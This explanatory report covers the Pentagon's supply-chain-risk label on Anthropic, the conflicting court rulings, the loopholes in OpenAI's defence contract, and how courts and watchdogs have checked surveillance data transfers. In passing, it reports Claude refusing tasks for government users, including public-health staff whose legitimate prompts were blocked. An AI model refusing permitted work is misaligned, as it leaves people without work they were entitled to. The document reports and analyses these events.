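Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. A formal determination followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, also told staff to block Anthropic's tools.

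### Two laws and two rulings

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that backed Anthropic, explains that Hegseth's determination relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The second ruling came from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

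| | Lin's ruling, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
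| No hearing beforehand | Violated due process | Acceptable, since the company could respond afterwards |
| Result | For Anthropic on almost every claim | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The definitions explain much of the difference. Lin saw no reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the test under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

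The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, and the wording of the statutes can't explain that disagreement. Lin relied on Hegseth's post about Anthropic's "arrogance" and on a Pentagon memo that linked the company's growing risk to its statements in the press. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because the company had refused a contract term. Lin was also judging the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced online, which look more like punishment than a purchasing decision does.

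Lin and the majority emphasised different facts about who controls Claude. Lin noted that an installed model doesn't change and that the Pentagon tests each new one before using it. The majority replied that the Pentagon can't use the same version forever, and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. The majority also said that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The two accounts are compatible because a supplier can decide how its next model behaves even if it can't change one already in use.

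Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

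On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

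Neither case could restore the limit on surveillance. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose any AI supplier, so a final victory would lift the penalties on Anthropic but would not put its terms back into a Pentagon contract.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is about democratic control. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide the future of the armed forces. The appeals court majority agreed that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, added in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses leaves the military unsure whether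 an essential tool will work.

That uncertainty could matter in combat, because no commander would want to wait for the company's answer during an attack. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

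The argument is weaker for domestic surveillance, since officials who want to analyse millions of Americans' records can normally settle the terms beforehand. It also depends on elected officials having already decided what is allowed. But "lawful" can mean what government lawyers believe is allowed until a court corrects them, as the FBI's unlogged searches of Section 702 data showed. And a company that refuses to sell for one purpose doesn't stop the government from buying elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

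The government also argued that AI models are too opaque to trust. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". Justice Department lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon can't evaluate a model the way it evaluates hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But opacity also supports Anthropic's position. Anthropic set the surveillance limit partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and an official who can't predict a model's behaviour can't rule that out.

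### OpenAI's contract, phrase by phrase

Hours after the government punished Anthropic, its rival OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces parts of the contract, which allows use for "all lawful purposes" with some limits. After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced two more clauses on 2 March. The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of these people, including with personal data bought from companies.

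The reference to bought data is the clearest improvement. Axios' *Scoop* says the earlier version mentioned only "private information", which could have left out location, browsing and financial records sold by data brokers. The Atlantic reported that Anthropic's talks collapsed partly over the analysis of bulk data on Americans, so this could be a real concession. But the published clauses don't define "personal or identifiable information". A broker may sell a phone's movements without the owner's name, and the court in the Baltimore case recognised that movements alone can identify someone.

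The word "intentionally" is the most obvious loophole, because agencies collect Americans' messages under Section 702 only incidentally. An analyst who asked the system for a summary of the Istanbul target's messages would also get what the student in Ohio had written to the target, and could fairly say that he had not intended to watch her. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, thought the new wording was better but that "intentionally" left a very large gap.

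"U.S. persons and nationals" leaves out many people who live in the country, including foreign students, temporary workers and immigrants on parole. In surveillance law, a US person is normally a citizen or a lawful permanent resident, and "nationals" adds mainly people from American Samoa. Rahinah Ibrahim, as a student on a visa, would not have been a US person. The clause also cites the Fourth Amendment, which protects a wider group, so OpenAI could argue for a broader reading.

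"Consistent with applicable laws" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the ban agrees with existing law and adds to it, or that the ban covers only what the law already prohibits. On the second reading, the clause would not stop any lawful surveillance, including the kinds that worried Anthropic.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the surveillance laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the contract's limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It specifies by date which version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy applies, but for the surveillance statutes it gives only the years Congress first passed them.

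The second clause records what the Pentagon "understands" but doesn't itself impose a ban. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, warned that government lawyers could exploit the difference. He also argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" may imply watching someone over time, so a single question about who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight might not count as either.

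OpenAI also says the Pentagon has affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the system without a new agreement. That promise is not in the published clauses, and it restricts who may use the system but not what they may put into it. An officer in an ordinary command could still ask the system to summarise an NSA report. It is also unclear whether intelligence staff within an army or navy unit count as an "intelligence agency".

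OpenAI's best answer to these criticisms is that it doesn't rely on contract wording alone. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that it controls and updates, and some of its engineers have security clearance to work alongside the military. This is much more than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. A filter might well catch a request to track a named American, but it would be less likely to detect domestic surveillance in a spreadsheet of anonymous phone locations, or in fifty harmless-looking questions from different analysts.

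OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman doubts this is simple, because contractors usually have little right to stop work when the government breaches, though some types of agreement allow it. More ambiguous wording makes termination riskier, since OpenAI could owe damages if a court later preferred the Pentagon's reading. The excerpts don't settle this, and other parts of the contract could strengthen or weaken any of these clauses.

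### From a military summary to a police file

A separate clause in the contract bars use of the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That exception is wide, because the Act doesn't generally stop soldiers from telling the police what they have seen, and the 1981 statute on information from normal military operations expressly allows them to.

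Suppose the unit that guards a naval base in Virginia asks the system to summarise a month of gate reports. The summary notes that a grey van parked outside four times and gives its number plate. An officer emails the summary to the local police, who open a file on the van's owner.

The contract would probably not keep the summary from reaching the police. The unit wanted to protect its base, so it did not intentionally carry out domestic surveillance, and the 1981 statute seems to allow the email. OpenAI's filters would have checked only a routine request for a summary, made before anyone thought of sending it to the police. Once the officer sends the email, the contract does little to restrict what happens next, because the published clauses cover uses of the "AI System", while the police are using a piece of text and never signed the contract. Anthropic's terms would not have prevented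 this either, since four sightings of a van would not be considered mass surveillance. The Pentagon's TALON reports on protesters also began as an effort to protect bases.

If the police instead ask the base to run 4,000 number plates through the system, the clause would probably forbid it, because that is law enforcement work and hard to describe as the normal course of military operations. A filter might also flag such an unusual request, or one of OpenAI's engineers might notice it. As with a list of names under the EU AI Act, much depends on why the military ran the system.

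### Microsoft's withdrawal and Palantir's reversal

Microsoft has shown that a supplier can enforce its terms against a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources in the unit said officers searched the calls for grounds to detain people in the West Bank. Palestinians there live under military law, so this was not a transfer to a civilian agency.

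Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In September its president, Brad Smith, said that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, and did not read the stored material, out of respect for the customer's privacy.

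An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May 2025, had found no evidence of a breach, so the company acted only after journalists told it where to look. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the calls out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could stop providing the service, but it could not undo an arrest based on the calls or make the unit delete them.

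Palantir's deportation work for ICE shows how easily a company can drop a limit it set for itself. During Trump's first term, Palantir refused such work, citing the risk to human rights. ICE awarded it the 2025 contract without competition and renewed the contract that September, bringing its value to about $60 million, according to The Washington Post's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations*.

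Palantir's executives cited a change in public opinion and a reorganisation of ICE. Trump had ordered the criminal investigations branch, for which Palantir already worked, to prioritise immigration enforcement. The second reason is partly convincing, because Palantir had defined its limit by the branch it served, and that limit lost much of its meaning when the government changed the branch's job. A limit defined by purpose, such as "no selecting people for deportation", would have been harder to get round, though Palantir could still have abandoned it.

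Some Palantir employees resigned, and 13 former employees accused the leadership of "normalizing authoritarianism". The chief executive, Alex Karp, told Wired that he had stopped uses of the software that broke the company's code of conduct, but said the immigration work did not break it. In a July 2025 letter to Amnesty International, however, Palantir wrote that it was "not an oversight authority" for questioning the executive branch, a position close to Hegseth's view of a supplier's role.

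### What a supplier can enforce

Technical refusal is the fastest safeguard, because a filter can block a request before there is any output to pass on. It can also block legitimate work, as public health staff found when the commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts. The September ruling adds a legal risk, because the majority treated a supplier's ability to restrict its product as the danger itself. OpenAI controls its filters, so it can restrict its product at least as much as Anthropic could. The Pentagon has accepted this arrangement for now, but if it changed its mind, the majority's reasoning could apply to OpenAI.

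An audit can find misuse that a filter misses, if the supplier can see enough. Microsoft could check how much storage a customer used, but not whose calls were stored there. OpenAI's cleared engineers may see more, though secrecy rules could stop them from telling the public what they find.

A supplier's threat to withdraw works best while the customer has no good alternative. Replacing a system takes time, and the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. But a new supplier isn't bound by the old one's terms, so the limit lasts only if competitors insist on something similar. Hegseth's January 2026 order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract was meant to prevent them from doing so, and Henderson's warning suggests how the label could discourage the next company from trying.

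Suppliers could also ask their military customers to label AI results as AI-generated, state what they were made for and record who receives them. Neither Anthropic's terms, as Lin described them, nor OpenAI's published clauses include such a duty. This duty would not bind the police, but an officer who read about the grey van would at least know that software had written the summary and whom to ask about it.

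## Which courts, legislatures and watchdogs have stopped or reversed a transfer?

A supplier's contract binds only its customer, but courts, parliaments and watchdogs can act on the agencies themselves. They can stop a transfer, narrow it, get a remedy for the people it harmed, or make it public so that others can act. Speed and durability also matter. A ruling that takes ten years does little for the people affected in the meantime, and a ban has little effect if officials work around it within months.

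### Total Information Awareness

After the September 11 attacks, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened an office to develop software for detecting terrorist plots. Its central project, Total Information Awareness (TIA), would have combined many tools into one system that searched records such as travel bookings, purchases and phone calls for suspicious patterns. DARPA planned to let other organisations experiment with the tools, so software from military research could have ended up searching ordinary Americans' records. The office's research programmes cost $137.5 million in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*.

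The project drew wide press attention in November 2002. Early in 2003 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that threatened its funding unless the government submitted a detailed report by 20 May. The Pentagon delivered the report and renamed the project from Total Information Awareness (TIA) to Terrorism Information Awareness. That summer the press learned that the same office was planning an online market where people could bet on events such as terrorist attacks. Wyden said the plan gave him another reason to push for ending the project (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, Government Executive, 2003). In September Congress removed TIA's funding and closed the office.

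The same law let several of the office's projects, including research on wargames and translation, stay at DARPA. The explanatory statement in the Congressional Record (2003) adds that the agreement did not stop the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the intelligence agencies' classified budget, from using "processing, analysis and collaboration" tools. According to an extract published by beSpacific, agencies could deploy these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

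David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told IEEE Spectrum that ending Total Information Awareness (TIA) does not stop government data-mining projects but "drives them underground". In 2006, National Journal reported that two main parts of TIA had moved, under new names, to a research group at NSA headquarters.

Congress wrote the exception deliberately, to keep the tools away from Americans without denying them to intelligence agencies working abroad. No public evidence shows that the surviving tools were later used to pick out Americans for a civilian agency, but their classified budget makes such evidence hard to find. Congress stopped the public programme in less than two years, but it also gave up most of the public's ability to check what happened next.

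### The National Applications Office

American spy satellites have long photographed the United States for work such as mapping and disaster relief. The Civil Applications Committee handled requests for the images. In 2005 a panel led by Keith Hall, a former head of the agency that runs the satellites, found that the committee served scientists well but that police and homeland security officials had no predictable way to get classified images. SpaceNews reports that the panel recommended a new office funded from the intelligence budget. In 2007 the director of national intelligence chose the Department of Homeland Security to run the office, which was called the National Applications Office.

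This would have been an output transfer, because the intelligence agencies would have kept their satellites and passed on images and analysis. Nothing in the public plans depended on a machine-learning model.

Congress barred DHS from starting the office until DHS had certified that it was lawful and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had reviewed the certification. GAO was not satisfied, because DHS wanted to open the office before settling the legal questions about police requests. It recommended clear definitions so that staff could recognise and refuse such requests until those questions were settled. Representative Jane Harman introduced a bill to deny the office funding. She and another member of the House intelligence committee also asked DHS for a review, according to the ACLU.

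Janet Napolitano, the new secretary, cancelled the office on 23 June 2009. The Washington Times (2009) reported that it had never operated, so no police force had to give anything up and nobody needed a remedy. According to CBS News' *Napolitano Kills U.S. Satellite Program*, she consulted local officials and concluded that other ways of sharing information mattered more, so privacy may not have been the deciding reason. The office was probably easier to cancel because its intended users didn't much want it.

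The decision left the older policy unchanged, so police could still obtain satellite images under it. Congress and DHS had stopped one expansion but not the transfers themselves, as the satellite agencies' work on the Mexican border in 2025 also shows.

### Europol's deletion order

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, could order an agency to delete data, which the American auditors could not do. His dispute with Europol concerned data that came mainly from national police forces, so it is better evidence about the force of such an order than about military AI.

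Europol may normally analyse data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects, victims, witnesses and their contacts, so staff have to work out whether each person in the data fits one of these categories. This is slow because a single phone can take up to three days to analyse and police may seize hundreds in one investigation. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, governments sent Europol huge amounts of data, including the phone logs of people who were merely near the Bataclan concert hall. Solomon's *‘They protect the law while breaking it’* (2026), a joint investigation with two other outlets, describes an internal report of February 2019 that found 99 per cent of Europol's operational data in a system meant only for the first stage of processing.

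Europol told the EDPS about the problem that April, and the EDPS opened an inquiry. He reprimanded Europol in September 2020, but Europol still set no suitable time limit for sorting the data. On 3 January 2022, he ordered Europol to sort new data within six months of receiving it and existing data within twelve months, and to erase whatever it had not sorted by then (EDPS, 2022).

An amended Europol law took effect on 28 June, days before the first deadline would have fallen in early July. eucrim's *EDPS Action for Annulment against Parts of New Europol Regulation* explains that two transitional articles let governments retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had already sent. For new data, the law extended the six-month limit to up to 18 months, or three years in justified cases.

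Legislators are entitled to relax a rule they consider unworkable, and Europol had a real difficulty, because it often can't tell whether someone in a dataset is relevant without analysing the data first. But the amendment also let Europol keep data that the EDPS had found it was holding unlawfully, and an agency that expects legislators to do this has less reason to obey the next order.

The EDPS asked the EU courts to annul the two articles. In September 2023 the General Court refused to hear the case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023), the General Court reasoned that the EDPS, like any private party, had to show that the law directly concerned him. The court held that the amendment changed the rules he enforced without changing his powers. It also held that he couldn't rely on his own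 order, because an administrative decision can't limit what legislators do.

Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, an adviser to the Court of Justice, disagreed in May 2025 and concluded that the EDPS could sue. The Court did not follow him and ruled against the EDPS on 17 November 2026 (Baldari 2026, *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*). On a Swedish digital rights site, Alexandersson (2026) stresses in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* that the ruling does not make the amendment lawful. The Court did not decide whether Europol's continued use of the data respects fundamental rights.

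More than four years of litigation therefore left the main question unanswered. Someone whose data Europol holds could still challenge the law indirectly, by contesting how Europol treated that data. But a person whose phone was near the Bataclan in 2015 is unlikely to know that Europol has their data.

The EDPS has kept some influence through early review. Europol consults him before starting risky new processing, and he issued eight opinions in 2025, according to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). One opinion covered the use of machine-learning models to categorise unsorted data. These models might do in hours what staff could not do in months, but a mistake could label a bystander as a suspect's associate. Another covered the watchlist for ETIAS, the EU's planned system for screening visa-exempt travellers. The EDPS told Europol to write down detailed criteria for adding people and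 to check regularly whether each entry still meets them. That advice covers much of what went wrong in the lorry driver's case.

The older problems persist. In February 2026 the EDPS said he would stop monitoring the original system, although 15 of his 150 recommendations, some on core security safeguards, remained open. Solomon also reports claims by former officials that Europol concealed another system from the EDPS, which Europol denies. In July the campaign group Front-Lex asked the EDPS to ban Europol data processing that it called unlawful, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026).

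The European Commission proposed a new Europol law on 24 June 2026. Bellaert (2026) argues in *With greater power comes no extra accountability* that it would widen the agency's powers without fixing its oversight. Statewatch objects in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) that Europol would gain unprecedented access to personal data.

### Standing watchdogs

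The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counter-terrorism programmes. Its five members can read classified files and question officials, but the board can only advise. Its remit is limited to counter-terrorism, so it may be unable to review the use of an intelligence result in a purely immigration or benefits decision.

The board's best-known report, published in January 2014, concerned an output transfer. The NSA had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, searching them for contacts of suspected terrorists and passing leads to the FBI. The board concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court also ruled against the programme, and Congress ended it in 2015. In 2019 the NSA gave up the narrower programme that had replaced it.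 The board began its review only after Edward Snowden's 2013 leak made the details public.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. Without a quorum, staff can continue existing work, but the board can't open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. A judge ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July.

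Inspectors general have broader access within a single department. They can demand its records and must report to Congress as well as to the department's head. They can't order changes, and the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments can block some investigations on national security grounds if they tell Congress. Even so, inspectors general produced much of the best evidence on TALON, the FBI's searches and the DEA's use of intelligence tips. They can also decline to investigate, as the Social Security Administration's audit office did with the false death entries.

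Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. That September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. She did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again. The offices still exist, and the Justice Department's inspector general, whom Trump did not dismiss, published the review of FBI searches the same year. But an inspector general who can be dismissed without warning may hesitate to start an unwelcome inquiry.

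Even an inspector general who is secure in the job usually has authority over only one department. If the Pentagon passes a name to DHS and DHS passes it to a city's police, at least three oversight bodies would have to cooperate to trace it, and the city may have no equivalent of the two federal inspectors general.

Belgium has a partial solution. Its Standing Intelligence Agencies Review Committee, known as Committee R, oversees the civilian and military intelligence services for parliament. Since 2016 those services have shared a database on people linked to terrorism with the police and other users, including the prison service and the immigration office. Committee R and the supervisory body for police information inspect the database jointly. They can see which service entered a name, what it wrote and who consulted the entry, and the police supervisor can order corrections to police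 data. A similar pair of inspectors could have traced the lorry driver's flag from the analyst to the roadside. They would have more trouble tracing a name passed on by telephone, because joint inspection applies to the shared database.

### The cases compared

The times in the table are approximate. Unless marked otherwise, they run from the start of the practice or plan to the decision that checked it.

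| Case | Main check | Outcome | Time | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Information Awareness | Congress's budget | Stopped | Under 2 years | Partly; work continued in secret budgets |
| National Applications Office | Spending condition, auditors, new secretary | Stopped | 2 years | Yes; older route stayed open |
| Europol's unsorted data | Data protection supervisor | Deletion ordered | Almost 3 years from inquiry | No; law changed within 6 months |
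| NSA phone records | Leak, oversight board, court, Congress | Stopped | 14 years | Yes |
| German counter-terrorism database | Constitutional court | Narrowed | 6 years | Mostly; second ruling needed |
| German intelligence sharing rules | Constitutional court | Narrowed | 9 years from complaint | Disputed; new complaint |
| hessenDATA | Constitutional court | Narrowed | 5 years | Disputed; new complaint |
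| Palantir in New Orleans | Press | Exposed, then stopped | 6 years | Yes |
| Baltimore's planes | New mayor, appeals court | Stopped | 1 year | Yes |
| Navy search in *Dreyer* | Appeals court | Ruled unlawful; no remedy | 4 years | Conviction evidence stayed in use |
| FBI searches of Section 702 data | System changes, audits, Congress | Narrowed | 13 years | Mostly; searches rose in 2025 |
| *Hasbajrami* | Trial court | Ruled unlawful; no remedy | 13 years | Not binding on other courts |
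| EncroChat | EU Court of Justice | Narrowed | 4 years | Depends on national courts |
| *Ibrahim* | Trial court | Remedy | 9 years | Partly; a second listing remained |
| *Fikre* | Supreme Court | Lawsuit could continue | 14 years | Undecided |
| Medicaid data for ICE | Trial court | Narrowed | 2 months | Partly; addresses later allowed |
| Shin Bet tracking, 2020 ruling | Supreme Court | Narrowed | 6 weeks | Partly; resumed under a new law |
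| Shin Bet tracking, 2021 ruling | Supreme Court | Narrowed | 1 year | Mostly; brief return that November |
| Social Security death entries | Agency reversal after exposure | Remedy | 2 months | Partly; another marker replaced them |
| Telangana food cards | Supreme Court | Remedy for some | 3 to 8 years | Unclear |
| Dutch army centre | Press, then minister | Stopped | 8 months | Yes; new law proposed |
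| TALON | Press, inspector general | Stopped | 4 years | Partly; reports moved to the FBI |
| Soldiers in Los Angeles | Trial court | Narrowed | 3 months | No; on hold within days |

The table can't show how often checks succeed, because it includes only cases that became public, many of them through journalists, leaks or lawsuits. Most output transfers probably never become public. The table also misses successes that nobody outside the agency hears about, such as when a lawyer at an intelligence service refuses to pass a weak lead to the police.

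### Why some checks lasted

The rank of a legal rule seems to matter more than its clarity. A clear rule helped in Baltimore, Germany and the Dutch case, but the EDPS had one too. Europol had broken an ordinary EU law, which legislators could amend in a few months. The German judgments rest on the constitution, so parliaments can pass new surveillance laws but can't simply vote away the limits, and complainants can challenge the new laws in the same court.

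Most of the court rulings also required a plaintiff with standing. People with standing often lack evidence, and the EDPS lacked standing despite having years of evidence. Winning in court does not guarantee a remedy, as Hasbajrami found. Several of the quickest and most complete successes, including those against the National Applications Office and the Dutch army centre, involved no plaintiff.

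Controlling the funding worked well for Congress because lawmakers could act before any agency had used the tool on the public. This approach fails when the budget is secret or when someone else pays, as in New Orleans and Baltimore.

Published counts make it possible to tell whether a limit is working, though they rarely stop a transfer by themselves. The FBI's figures made this possible for Section 702 searches, although they excluded searches made with the unlogged filter. In Israel, critics could argue that the tracking was disproportionate partly because the Health Ministry had published how many people it quarantined and how many were infected. Without such figures, a court that limited the vetting of travellers against intercepted messages would struggle to know whether agencies had complied.

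These features may matter less than they appear to, because many of the lasting successes ended something officials could easily do without. The satellite office had never opened, Baltimore's flights had ended before the appeals court ruled, and the Shin Bet was already handing tracing back to the Health Ministry. Europol, by contrast, had built most of its analysis around the data it was supposed to delete, and governments changed the law to protect that work. In Hesse, where police also relied on the disputed power, the Constitutional Court did not end it immediately.
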